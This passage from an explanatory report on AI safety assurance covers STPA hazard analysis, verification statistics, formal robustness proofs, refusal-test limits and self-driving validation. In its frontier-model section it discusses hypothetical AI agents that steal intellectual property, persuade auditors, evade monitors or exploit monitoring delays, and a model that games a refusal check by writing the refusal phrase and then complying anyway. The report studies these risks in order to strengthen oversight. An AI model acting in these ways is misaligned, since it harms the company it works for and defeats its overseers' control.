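The total is about 0.00108, or 0.11%, which is nearly eleven times the first answer. Engineers call this common-cause failure. If p is the miss rate of each detector and β is the share of misses with a common cause, the probability that both miss is approximately:

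P = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Even with β at 1%, the probability is about double the independent figure. The effect grows as the detectors improve. Bloomfield and Rushby describe two systems that each fail once in 10,000 demands. If their failures were independent, both would fail together once in 100 million demands. With β at 10%, they would fail together about once in 100,000, a thousand times as often.

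A learned component's miss rate is also an average over many conditions, which can hide shared failures. Suppose each detector misses half of all signs in fog and none in clear weather, and 2% of signs appear in fog. Each detector then misses 1% of signs overall, as before. But both detectors miss the same sign in 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5% of cases, even if their errors within the fog are unrelated. This is fifty times the 0.01% expected if their errors were independent overall. The analyst therefore needs separate branches for fog and clear weather.

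Two neural networks can also fail for the same reason without anyone being able to see that reason on the road. If they learned from the same images, or from images labelled by the same program, they may have learned the same mistakes. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that there is no feasible way to validate that such systems fail independently, partly because some scenes are hard for any system to interpret. They mention an accident involving a Cruise self-driving taxi and ask whether any test set would have included a pedestrian being thrown under the wheels. Tests can support modest confidence in independence and can reveal signs that it is absent. Bloomfield and Rushby would therefore use a second AI system to make emergencies rarer, and rely on a simpler, conventionally engineered backup when an emergency occurs.

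### STPA: harm without a failed part

In 2018, an Uber self-driving car hit and killed a woman in Arizona, although its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, so it never correctly predicted her path. A fault tree that covered only missed detections would not have identified this failure.

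Nancy Leveson of MIT developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, for accidents that arise from the way parts interact. It treats safety as a problem of control, and it has four stages. For the stop-sign car they might go like this:

1. Define the losses and hazards. The loss is an injury. STPA uses "hazard" for a state of the whole system that leads to a loss in the worst conditions, such as the car entering a junction without stopping.
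2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands and what information comes back. The decision component commands the brakes, and it relies on a database of signs that the detector has reported.
3. Find the unsafe control actions. For every command, analysts ask whether harm could follow if the command is missing, if it is given when it should not be, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it lasts too long or stops too soon. Here, the decision component might release the brakes too soon.
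4. Work out the loss scenarios, which explain why this could happen. Suppose a parked van hides the sign as the car approaches. The detector correctly reports no visible sign, the database deletes the old entry as its designers intended, and the decision component releases the brakes because it has no sign to stop for.

Every part in this scenario meets its specification. The analysis adds a requirement that the database keep a stop sign until the car has passed it. Testing the detector more thoroughly would never have produced that requirement, because the detector is not at fault.

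In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to three AI systems: a warning system for sepsis in premature babies, an automatic insulin pump and image generators that artists use for storyboards. The steps transferred but needed adapting where models were opaque or their outputs complex. People also disagree about which effects of an image generator are harmful, whereas everyone agrees that a plane crash is. *RL-STPA* (2026) similarly concludes that analysts must reinterpret the steps when a controller's rules come from training rather than from an engineer.

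### Analysing the dataset

If weaknesses in a model often come from its data, analysts should examine the data before anyone trains on it. ISO/PAS 8800 recommends a safety analysis of the dataset's requirements, design and implementation. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes how to adapt existing methods to do this. Analysts can run FMEA on the steps of collecting and labelling images, or use a fault tree to trace a missed pedestrian back to a lack of similar examples. They can also use a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which applies words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each part of a plan. For example, applying "no" to night-time pedestrians prompts analysts to check whether the dataset has any.

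Some defects in data make test results misleading. If neighbouring frames from one video go into both the training and the test data, the model is tested on images nearly identical to those it trained on. Abbaspour and colleagues describe research on two mapping datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, whose training and test data often cover the same places. Measured performance dropped significantly when the researchers separated the data by location. Running more tests on the original data would have given the same inflated score.

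An example requirement in the same paper shows why checking a dataset against its specification is not enough. It allows labelled pedestrians to be at most 70% hidden, so a picture of someone 70.1% hidden fails the check. The limit may be reasonable, since people find it hard to label someone they can barely see. But a safety analyst would ask what the car will do about a child who is 80% hidden behind a van, and a dataset could pass this check without containing any such child.

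### Applying the methods to frontier models

One advantage of STPA over FMEA for frontier models is that analysts can include the people and procedures around a model without understanding its internal workings. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied STPA to a company that uses an AI agent for research on confidential code without knowing whether the agent is trustworthy. Korbak and colleagues had already sketched a safety case for this situation. Mylius focused on one loss, the theft of the company's intellectual property, and one of 18 hazards, then traced four unsafe control actions to their possible causes.

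Several of the causes were human or organisational. Staff might detect an attempted theft but delay the shutdown because of pressure to finish a project, and the security team might lack the authority to overrule research managers. The agent might persuade a human auditor to approve suspicious work. On the technical side, a command to erase the agent's memory might fail without anyone noticing, because nothing checks that it worked. A list of threats that covers only what the model could do would probably miss the delayed shutdown and the security team's lack of authority.

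The evidence that STPA found more is fairly weak. Mylius was the only judge, and the comparison was with a sketch that was never meant to be exhaustive. Mylius also accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. A fairer trial would give two teams the same system and the same number of hours, with only one using STPA. A pilot at Google provides some encouraging evidence from ordinary software. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects that, if found earlier, would probably have led to the prevention of at least four major incidents.

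*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) widens the search for causes with prompts to help analysts find AI-specific ones at each point in a control loop. The prompts cover a simple control arrangement and do not yet fully address groups of agents or systems that modify themselves.

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied how staff at a generic frontier company, reconstructed from public documents, might lose the ability to audit, reverse or stop an AI coding agent's changes in time. They set aside FMEA and fault trees because control might be lost gradually, with no failed part and no obvious starting event. They also declined to estimate probabilities, since there has been no catastrophic loss of control from which to calculate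 a rate.

The first of the three methods used, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis, looks for gaps in a plan for running a system. Here the plan came from companies' published safety frameworks and from legislation. The analysis produced about 50 items. For example, the documents named someone who could expand the agent's use but nobody who could reduce it. A company may have such a person without saying so publicly.

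STPA then showed how an order to stop the agent could come too late. This is a realistic concern, as OpenAI reported in March 2026 that its monitoring of internal coding agents had a delay of about 30 minutes, which is long enough for an agent to change a lot of code. A test of whether the monitor recognises bad behaviour would miss this problem, because the monitor could be right every time and still be too slow.

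The third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, examines how ordinary variations in people's work can combine to cause harm. Carlucci and colleagues noticed that the same policies govern the agent's permissions, the review of its code and the thresholds for alerts. If staff relax each of these a little to work faster, several safeguards weaken together. This is the common-cause problem again, but it involves no failure that a fault tree could include. Carlucci and colleagues also suggest that reviewers who read the agent's explanation before its code will tend to confirm the explanation.

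Carlucci and colleagues argue that tests of the model alone would not have found these problems. This is convincing, because the problems lie in the organisation. The researchers had no operational data, so whether the problems occur in practice is unknown. They discarded two of their own ideas, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and the other because it was ordinary software quality control. A more serious limitation is that the third method assumes everyone and everything is trying to do the job properly, so it does not cover an agent that deliberately evades its monitors.

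### Nobody can show that the list is complete

In STPA, analysts can check that they have asked all four questions about every command in the diagram, but they have no similar way to check that the diagram contains every command that matters. Bloomfield and Rushby blame many system failures on engineers who drew the system's boundary too narrowly and left out the wider organisation or society. For a general-purpose model, analysts would have to consider every function it might perform. A safety case can therefore claim that the developer controlled every hazard they identified, but not that they identified them all.

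People also disagree about what belongs on the list. Feakins and colleagues point out that some work on frontier models counts only catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. A model that flatters its users might cause psychological harm well below that level, and it is unclear who should decide whether the developer must include that harm.

Carlucci and colleagues got different findings from three methods, which suggests that using several helps. But the same researchers applied all three to the same public documents, so all three could miss anything those documents left out. Analysts can check the causes they proposed against records of past incidents, and monitoring in the field can reveal hazards that nobody foresaw. Both work well for stop signs, where a near miss can lead to a correction before anyone is hurt. They are much less reassuring when the first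 serious failure might be irreversible, although Bloomfield and Rushby think that detecting near misses could still give early warning.

Language models could make extra analyses less work, and Carlucci and colleagues have already used them to suggest scenarios. These tools also need checking. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI-assisted safety tools and finds hazards such as a report that is released with unresolved errors, or a tampered system description that misdirects the analysis.

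A developer can roughly estimate how many hazards an analysis has missed by having two teams analyze the same system independently. Suppose each team finds 20 hazards and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards, so if the teams worked independently, it probably found about half of all the hazards. That suggests a total of about 40, of which the two teams together found 30 and missed about 10. The estimate is too low if both teams tend to notice the same things, which is likely if they had the same training or read the same documents. A developer would learn more from a second team with a different background, even if the two lists were harder to reconcile.

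## What can a verification report establish about a trained model?

Safety analysis turns hazards into requirements, and verification checks whether the model meets them. A reviewer can do little with a reported pass without knowing what the model had to do, what would have counted as a failure, and how hard the team tried to make it fail.

### What a sound report contains

As Hawkins summarises it, ISO/PAS 8800 asks for evidence that an AI system meets its safety requirements, and for confidence that it does nothing unintended. For the stop-sign detector, a sound report would contain:

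- The requirement, such as SR1 (95% of frames within 80 metres of a stop sign), and the exact version of the model that the team tested.
- The test cases, each with a criterion for passing or failing. Ways of choosing cases include studying the requirements, dividing the inputs into classes that the model should treat alike, trying values at the limits (such as a sign at exactly 80 metres) and guessing at likely errors.
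- The origin of the test data, with evidence that people outside the development team assembled it.
- The coverage of the input space, including the conditions that have few images or none.
- The results for each condition, as counts and not only percentages.
- The known shortfalls. If the detector meets a requirement in only part of its input space, the team must tell the vehicle's engineers.

Results for each condition matter because verifiers deliberately collect hard images. Suppose a detector finds 99% of signs in clear weather and 80% in fog. It would score 89.5% on a test set that is half fog, but would find 98.6% of signs on roads where 2% of them appear in fog. An engineer could not learn from either figure alone that the detector misses one in five signs in fog.

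### How many trials are enough?

Suppose a model passes every one of n tests. If it really fails in a share p of cases, and the tests are independent, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

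p ≈ 3/n

Ruling out a failure rate of 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| One in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million |
| One in a billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion |

The last row shows why Bloomfield and Rushby don't accept testing alone for critical systems. Good coverage also takes a lot of test data. The stop-sign detector's listed conditions allow 1,728 combinations, so ruling out a 0.1% failure rate in each would take more than five million images.

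The same reasoning applies when some trials fail. Suppose the detector finds the sign in 960 of 1,000 frames. That 96% is above the rate SR1 requires, but it doesn't establish 95% accuracy at 95% confidence, because a detector whose true rate was exactly 95% would do at least this well about 8% of the time. The team would have needed at least 962 correct frames. If the detector's true rate is 96%, the team would need about 2,700 frames for an 80% chance of showing that it exceeds 95%.

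"95% confidence" describes the test procedure. A model that fails more often than the bound would pass at most 5% of the time. The 95% figure is not the probability that this particular model meets the bound. Repeating the procedure weakens the guarantee. If a team retrains a model ten times and tests each version on 3,000 fresh trials, there is a 40% chance that at least one version passes without a failure, even if every version has a true failure rate of 0.1%. The report should therefore list every attempt, including those that failed.

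### Trials that count for less than one

The 3/n rule assumes that each trial is a fresh, independent draw from the conditions in which people will use the model. Video frames violate this assumption because consecutive frames are nearly the same picture. A useful approximation for the number of independent trials that they are worth is:

effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of frames of each sign, and ρ is the correlation between results on two frames of the same sign, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). Suppose the 1,000 frames show 50 signs, 20 frames each, and ρ is 0.5. The frames provide about as much evidence as 95 independent trials, and the lower bound on accuracy drops from just under 95% to about 93%. The team would learn more from filming new signs than from taking more frames of the old ones.

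Prompts written from templates have the same problem. A tester might insert 100 chemical names into each of 30 request templates and get 3,000 refusals from a language model. If the model responds only to the template's wording, the tester has in effect run 30 trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is nearly 10% instead of 0.1%.

Random trials also provide little evidence about attackers, who search for the rare prompt that works and then use it repeatedly. The bound covers only the conditions the team sampled. Applying it to real roads, or to users the model can tell are not testers, requires further evidence from validation.

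### Proving a property for every input in a range

Formal verification can establish something that no number of trials can: that a property holds for every input in a defined set. For image networks, the usual property is local robustness. Given an image x that the network classifies correctly, the verifier tries to prove that the network gives the same answer for every image x′ in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than ε:

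for all x′ with max |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε, class(x′) = class(x)

If ε is 1/255, every pixel may become lighter or darker by one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Even a small picture has too many variants to test one at a time, so the verifier calculates with ranges instead.

A simple verifier can fail to prove a property that is true. For example, a network might have one input, x, from 0 to 2, and score "stop sign" as x + 1 and "other sign" as x. "Stop sign" therefore always scores 1 higher. A verifier that calculates the range of each score separately gets 1 to 3 for "stop sign" and 0 to 2 for "other sign". The basic test, which *Veriphi* (2026) uses, is whether the correct class's lowest possible score exceeds every other class's highest. The network fails this test because 1 is less than 2.

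One remedy is to split the input range and check each piece. From 0 to 0.9, "stop sign" scores at least 1 and "other sign" at most 0.9, so the proof works there, as it does from 0.9 to 1.8 and from 1.8 to 2. The other remedy is to keep track of the fact that both scores depend on the same input, which can be done with a zonotope. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines this shape as a centre plus movements along fixed directions. If we write x as 1 + e, where e runs from −1 to 1, the scores become 2 + e and 1 + e, and subtracting them gives exactly 1.

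Real networks are harder to verify because many of their neurons output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. When a neuron's input could be positive or negative, the verifier has to approximate the neuron or check both cases, and the number of cases can double with each such neuron. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft specification on verifying AI, notes that the problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every network. It distinguishes a sound verifier, which never reports that a false property holds, from a complete one, which can confirm every true property. A safety case needs soundness above all, because an unsound verifier can supply a false proof, while an incomplete one may only leave a question open.

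### What verifiers can handle

Researchers compare their verification tools each year at a competition called VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reported 8 teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reported 11 teams and 30 sets. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer.

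The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines range calculations with splitting. Its results on some of the problem sets show how much depends on the network and the question:

| Network | Questions | Proved | Counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance, 300 neurons each | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Image classifier with 138 million parameters | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Simplified YOLO object detector | 72 | 66 | 0 |
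| Two small vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 45 | 0 | 36 |

The aircraft networks come closest to what a safety engineer wants. Each takes five numbers that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, so engineers can write a requirement that covers a range of encounters rather than a single image. Some of these requirements originally took days to check, but the best tools can now prove or disprove each one within two minutes.

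The traffic-sign networks, like the stop-sign detector, were trained on German images of 43 sign types. Two of the three classified more than 95% of German test images correctly. Yet no tool proved any robustness property for them, and α,β-CROWN found small image changes that caused misclassification in 36 of 45 cases. High accuracy on ordinary images is therefore poor evidence of robustness. These networks use very low-precision numbers to save computing power, so the result may not apply to other designs.

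The YOLO result looks more encouraging for the stop-sign detector, but the property is weak because the detector passes if at least one box still identifies the object, however many false boxes it draws elsewhere. The proof might therefore support SR1, which covers missed signs, but not SR2, which covers false detections. The network also used images of only 52 by 52 pixels.

Developers can train a network to make proofs easier, but this usually lowers its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe a classifier of small photographs that was right on 83.5% of test images, and a verifier could prove it robust to changes of up to 2/255 on 66.0% of them. A similar network trained for changes of 8/255 was right on 57.2% and provably robust on 35.5%. Each proof covers only small changes to one image. Claims about unchecked images still depend on sampling and are subject to the limits of the 3/n rule.

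### Who verifies the verifier?

A verifier is software and may have bugs. The competition's organisers penalised answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no penalties, although its developers had an AI write the program, a practice called "vibe coding".

Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 questions about vision transformers, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT may have been better at these questions, but a false proof would probably go unnoticed because the team that set them had removed most cases with known counterexamples. The organisers also penalised ACT for ten answers on other problem sets. A reviewer should want a second tool to confirm ACT's proofs. In the long term, the organisers want tools to produce proofs that another program can check.

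Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a property proved with a very narrow margin may not hold on the car's computer. The competition had to settle on one software version and a tolerance of 0.0001 to judge some counterexamples consistently. A verification report should likewise name the software and hardware on which the model will run.

### A small change is not fog

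None of these proofs about pixel changes would show that a stop-sign detector is safe in fog, because fog changes many pixels at once and by large amounts. In the haze test described earlier, the middle setting can move a black pixel halfway to white.

Verifiers cannot solve this by making ε larger. Averaging a picture of a stop sign and one of an empty road pixel by pixel gives a blend that differs from each original by at most 127.5 steps out of 255. A network that classifies both originals correctly cannot be robust to changes of that size around both, because it would have to classify the blend as both a stop sign and an empty road.

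A better approach is to describe the change itself and prove the property over a range of it, such as haze from 0 to 0.5. The competition includes problems of this kind. In one set, a camera moves or turns slightly in a room, and the best tools settled 99 of 100 questions, but the movements were on the scale of a hundredth of a millimetre. In another, a second network slants handwritten digits, and several tools settled all 72 questions. Those results apply to real slanted handwriting only to the extent that the second network imitates it accurately. For fog, the team would still have to show that its formula resembles real fog closely enough.

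### Checks while the system runs

Runtime verification checks each output as the system produces it. Developers can use it to limit the harm from a model whose behaviour they can't prove in advance. They put most of their verification effort into simpler guards around the model, and can then assume very little about the AI. Bloomfield and Rushby take the same approach with the simple backup they recommend for emergencies.

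For the stop-sign car, a guard might take the distance d to the next stop line on a map and enforce the following speed limit:

v ≤ √(2ad)

If the car can rely on braking at 3 metres per second squared, its speed limit is about 79 km/h at 80 metres from the line and 39 km/h at 20 metres. Engineers can prove that a short program enforces this rule for every speed and distance, but they could not prove anything comparable about the detector.

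The guard would miss a temporary stop sign at roadworks, or a sign added after the map was made. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that in driving it is difficult to build a guard that doesn't use AI to see. If the guard does use AI, the team would also need evidence about its perception, including whether it fails in the same conditions as the detector. Guards also need a precise requirement. A program can check whether a car is going too fast for a given distance, but not whether a chatbot's medical advice is wise.

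### Language models without a specification

A computer cannot check a requirement like "never give a harmful answer". *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) points out that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, and that no program can decide in every case whether a piece of code is secure. Testers therefore choose a proxy they can measure instead, such as a list of forbidden phrases, a program that scans code for known weaknesses, or another language model acting as a judge.

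A model's score on a refusal test can be a poor measure of its safety. Suppose testers count an answer as safe if it contains "I can't help with that". A model would pass if it wrote those words and then gave the instructions anyway, but fail if it steered a distressed person towards help without using the phrase. Benchmarks of general ability have a similar limitation, since a high score on medical exam questions is only indirect evidence that a model gives patients safe advice. A report on a refusal test can accurately claim that the model refused the requests on a particular list, according to a particular judge. The assurance argument must then include reasons to think this makes real harm unlikely.

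Even with a perfect specification, testers couldn't check every prompt. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) has about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a verifier that can only query the model may, in the worst case, have to try all of them. A verifier can avoid this only if it can use the model's internal structure, or if the set of prompts has a structure that lets the verifier analyze them together.

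Verifiers that analyze a model's internals are still far from handling a complete language model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) obtains proven bounds for early attention layers of GPT-2, a model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, also work one layer at a time. Their results could be joined into a proof about the whole model only if every possible output of one layer fell within the range of inputs verified for the next. At one layer of GPT-2, that range was still about five times too small.

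Their experiments also suggest that models may lack some of the desired properties. Replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's most likely next token in 21% of cases. Some of these changes may be harmless, because a synonym can fit a different continuation. But the finding matters to anyone who wants to prove that a model treats equivalent requests alike.

The same problem affects a monitor that reads a model's internal features, which are patterns of activity researchers have labelled with concepts. In one example, paraphrasing a request about growing a pathogen changed the leading features from ones about microbes to ones about workplace culture. The features came from a simpler stand-in network that imitates part of the model. Training the stand-in for verification reduced its largest proven error by about 90%, but only two or three of the top 20 features were certain to remain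 after a paraphrase. A developer who relies on such a monitor should test it on paraphrases.

### Bounds on a single prompt

A language model usually samples its answer at random from many possibilities, so one safe answer doesn't show that the next will be safe. BEAVER, a program by Wadhwa and colleagues, calculates bounds on the probability that the answer to a given prompt will satisfy a chosen check. It builds a tree of possible answers, token by token, always exploring the most probable unfinished branch. Suppose the acceptable answers it has found have a total probability of 70%, and the unacceptable ones 6%. The unexplored answers account for the other 24%, so the probability of an acceptable answer is between 70% and 94%. If the developer requires 95%, these bounds already prove that the prompt is risky, and BEAVER doesn't need to explore further.

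Wadhwa and colleagues ran the method on five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, checking for leaks of private data, insecure code and toxic language. It found up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a method based on random sampling, with fewer model runs. They also applied it to a sample of adversarial instructions and established with 95% confidence that, for every model and task, at least 42% of such instructions were risky.

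Proving that a prompt is safe is harder. To prove that the model will answer acceptably at least 99.9% of the time, BEAVER must examine answers whose probabilities add up to at least 99.9%. If a model writes 100 tokens and the most likely token has a 90% chance at every step, its most probable answer has a probability of only about 0.003%. The remaining probability is spread over an enormous number of other answers. BEAVER is therefore more useful for finding evidence against a safety claim than for proving it, at least when answers are long and varied.

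### Error bars and rare failures

Wadhwa and colleagues note that two runs of the same evaluation can lead to different conclusions about a model's safety. Suppose an old model refuses 97 of 100 dangerous requests and a new one refuses 99. If the requests are separate random samples, the standard error of the difference (how much it would typically vary by chance) is about two percentage points, as large as the apparent improvement. Giving both models the same requests and comparing their responses one by one would usually be more informative, but the testers would still need more than 100 requests.

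Very rare failures need a different approach. Ruling out a harmful answer that appears once in 10,000 attempts takes about 30,000 clean samples for each prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates probabilities of that size from just 500, using a technique called importance sampling. The researchers change the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. They sample from this version and give each harmful answer a weight that corrects for the change:

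estimated probability = (1/n) × Σ p(y)/q(y), summed over the harmful answers y

Here p(y) is the probability that the original model gives the answer y, and q(y) is the same probability for the unsafe version. Suppose the unsafe version gives harmful answers 10% of the time, and the original is a thousand times less likely to give each of those answers. About 50 of the 500 samples would be harmful, each with a weight of 0.001, so the estimated rate of harmful answers from the original would be one in 10,000.

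The estimate can be badly wrong if the unsafe version rarely gives a kind of harmful answer that the original does give. The 500 samples may contain none of those answers, and testers could not tell from the result that they were missing. Testers could make several unsafe versions in different ways and see whether the estimates agree, but even if they do, all the versions could be missing the same kind of harm.

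The judge's errors also matter more when failures are rare. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful and the judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000, about ten of every eleven flagged answers will be false alarms, even if the judge catches every harmful one. People can review the flagged answers and remove the false alarms. Harmful answers that the judge missed are harder to find because they are mixed in with thousands of safe ones. The team therefore needs to measure the judge's miss rate on answers that people have labelled as harmful.

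## What can a validation report show about real use?

A stop-sign detector can meet every requirement in its verification report and still make a car drive badly on real roads. Validation therefore tests the whole system in conditions close to real use. For a self-driving car, the evidence comes from simulation, closed tracks, supervised driving on public roads and, after release, records of how it performs.

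Engineers can simulate thousands of dangerous situations for a self-driving car without hurting anyone, but every part of the scene is a model that somebody built. On a test track, the car and the rain are real, but the pedestrian is usually a dummy and the engineers decide what happens. Tests on public roads include situations nobody planned. Dangerous ones are rare, though, and a trained operator usually takes over before a crash, so the engineers have to work out what the car would have done. Field data comes from real use, but passengers and other road users bear the risk while the company collects it.

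### When a simulation counts as evidence

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reports that by 2020 Waymo, the American robotaxi company, had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on public roads and simulated more than 10 billion. Simulating more miles reduces random error but doesn't correct mistakes in the simulator. Suppose a simulator lets a car brake at 5 metres per second squared on a wet road, but the real tyres allow only 4. From 20 metres per second, the simulated car stops in 40 metres and the real one needs 50. If an obstacle is 45 metres away, the car will stop in time in every simulation, however many are run, but will hit the obstacle on a real road.

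A simulator needs its own validation. The team can repeat a sample of the simulated manoeuvres on a track and compare the stopping distances, sensor readings and software decisions. The comparison has to include the conditions the safety argument relies on, since a good match on dry roads is poor evidence about wet ones. Some crashes are too dangerous to stage. The report should identify these, because the simulator's results for them are extrapolations.

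The mix of situations matters as much as the physics. A team can estimate the failure rate on real roads as:

failures per million miles = Σ wᵢfᵢ

Here wᵢ is how often situation i arises in a million miles, and fᵢ is the share of simulated runs of it that fail. Suppose another car cuts in 100 times per million miles, and the software fails in 0.01% of those runs. Suppose also that a closed lane appears twice per million miles, and the software fails in 5% of those runs. The cut-ins contribute 0.01 failures and the closed lanes 0.1, so the rarer situation adds ten times as much to the estimate. A situation missing from the list adds nothing to the estimate, however dangerous it is.

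Other drivers also react to what the car does. If a safety monitor brakes and no crash follows, the record does not show whether braking was necessary. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe how analysts use data from just before the intervention to simulate what would have happened without it. They warn that the answer depends on the model and may not be definitive.

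To study fatal crashes without waiting for new ones, Waymo researchers reconstructed past crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with the company's software in place of one driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the one who had to respond. This is useful evidence about crashes that people cause, but the sample contains only those crashes, so the study could not reveal a kind of crash that only the software would cause.

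### How many miles are enough?

Road tests avoid the problem of a wrong simulator, but they take a very long time. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how long by applying the reasoning behind the 3/n rule to miles driven. Americans died in road crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a self-driving car would need to drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

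A single death would raise the required test distance to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require observing 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take a hundred cars about 400 years. If self-driving cars are in fact 20% safer than human drivers, showing that they are safer takes about 5 billion miles, and the test would still succeed only about half the time. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so a few million miles could be enough to support a claim about injury rates.

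Safety engineers had already met this limit in ordinary software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examined systems for which the target can be one failure in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, showing that software meets this target would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer. Butler and Finelli found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer as engineers fix bugs, did not solve the problem. Running several separately written programs did not solve it either, because the calculation of their combined reliability assumes that they fail independently.

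Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by a different route. If assessors know nothing about a program except that it has run for n hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another m hours is roughly:

n / (n + m)

After 10,000 hours of testing without a failure, the odds of another 10,000 without one are about even, and the chance of a billion more is about one in 100,000. Supporting a stronger claim requires evidence from outside the test.

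### What earlier evidence can add

With Bayesian methods, assessors state how probable each failure rate seems before a road test, then update those probabilities with the results. But they can rarely justify a probability for every possible rate, and when the test produces few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the probabilities they made up.

Zhao and colleagues use a method called conservative Bayesian inference, which asks for much less. The assessor might defend only one statement, such as "we are 90% sure that the cars meet our engineering goal". The method then considers every set of starting probabilities that fits this statement and uses the least favourable one. When nobody has died, that worst case puts the 90% exactly at the goal and the other 10% just above the limit that the cars must not exceed. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the cars are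 within the limit is:

confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Here θ is the starting confidence, ε the goal and p the limit. Setting the result to 95% gives, very nearly:

n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

If the limit is the human death rate and the goal is a hundredth of it, the requirements are as follows.

| Starting confidence that the goal is met | Miles needed without a death |
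|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |

The starting confidence might come from a simple emergency system that engineers have verified by conventional means, or from the record of similar systems. This evidence has to be good because the result in the last row depends mostly on it. An assessor who was 95% sure at the start would need no miles. A reviewer should therefore question the 90% starting confidence at least as hard as the mileage.

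The method can also require far more miles than the classical approach once people die. In an example with 43 deaths, Zhao and colleagues calculate that even the assessor who began at 90% confidence would need about 79 billion miles to support a claim that the classical approach supports with 5 billion. The deaths are strong evidence against the belief that the cars are a hundred times safer than people, and that belief had reduced the mileage needed.

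Assessors who try to be conservative may still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion if their records are poor. Salako and Muhammad show this for a log that records when a safety monitor failed but not whether it missed a danger or braked for no reason. A company that plans to rely on field data therefore needs to decide what to record before it deploys the cars.

### What Waymo's record supports

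Waymo has far more driverless mileage than Kalra and Paddock could draw on. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. By Waymo's own analysis, they were in 82% fewer injury crashes (about 182 instead of 1,023) than average human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same places, and in 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death.

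Waymo must report nearly every contact to the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, while human drivers leave many crashes unreported. Waymo therefore raises the human injury figure to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers would still be about 74%. Crashes in which an airbag went off need less guesswork, and the reduction there is 82% with no correction. Waymo also weights the human figures towards the districts where its cars drive most. It cannot yet adjust for the time of day, and the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers.

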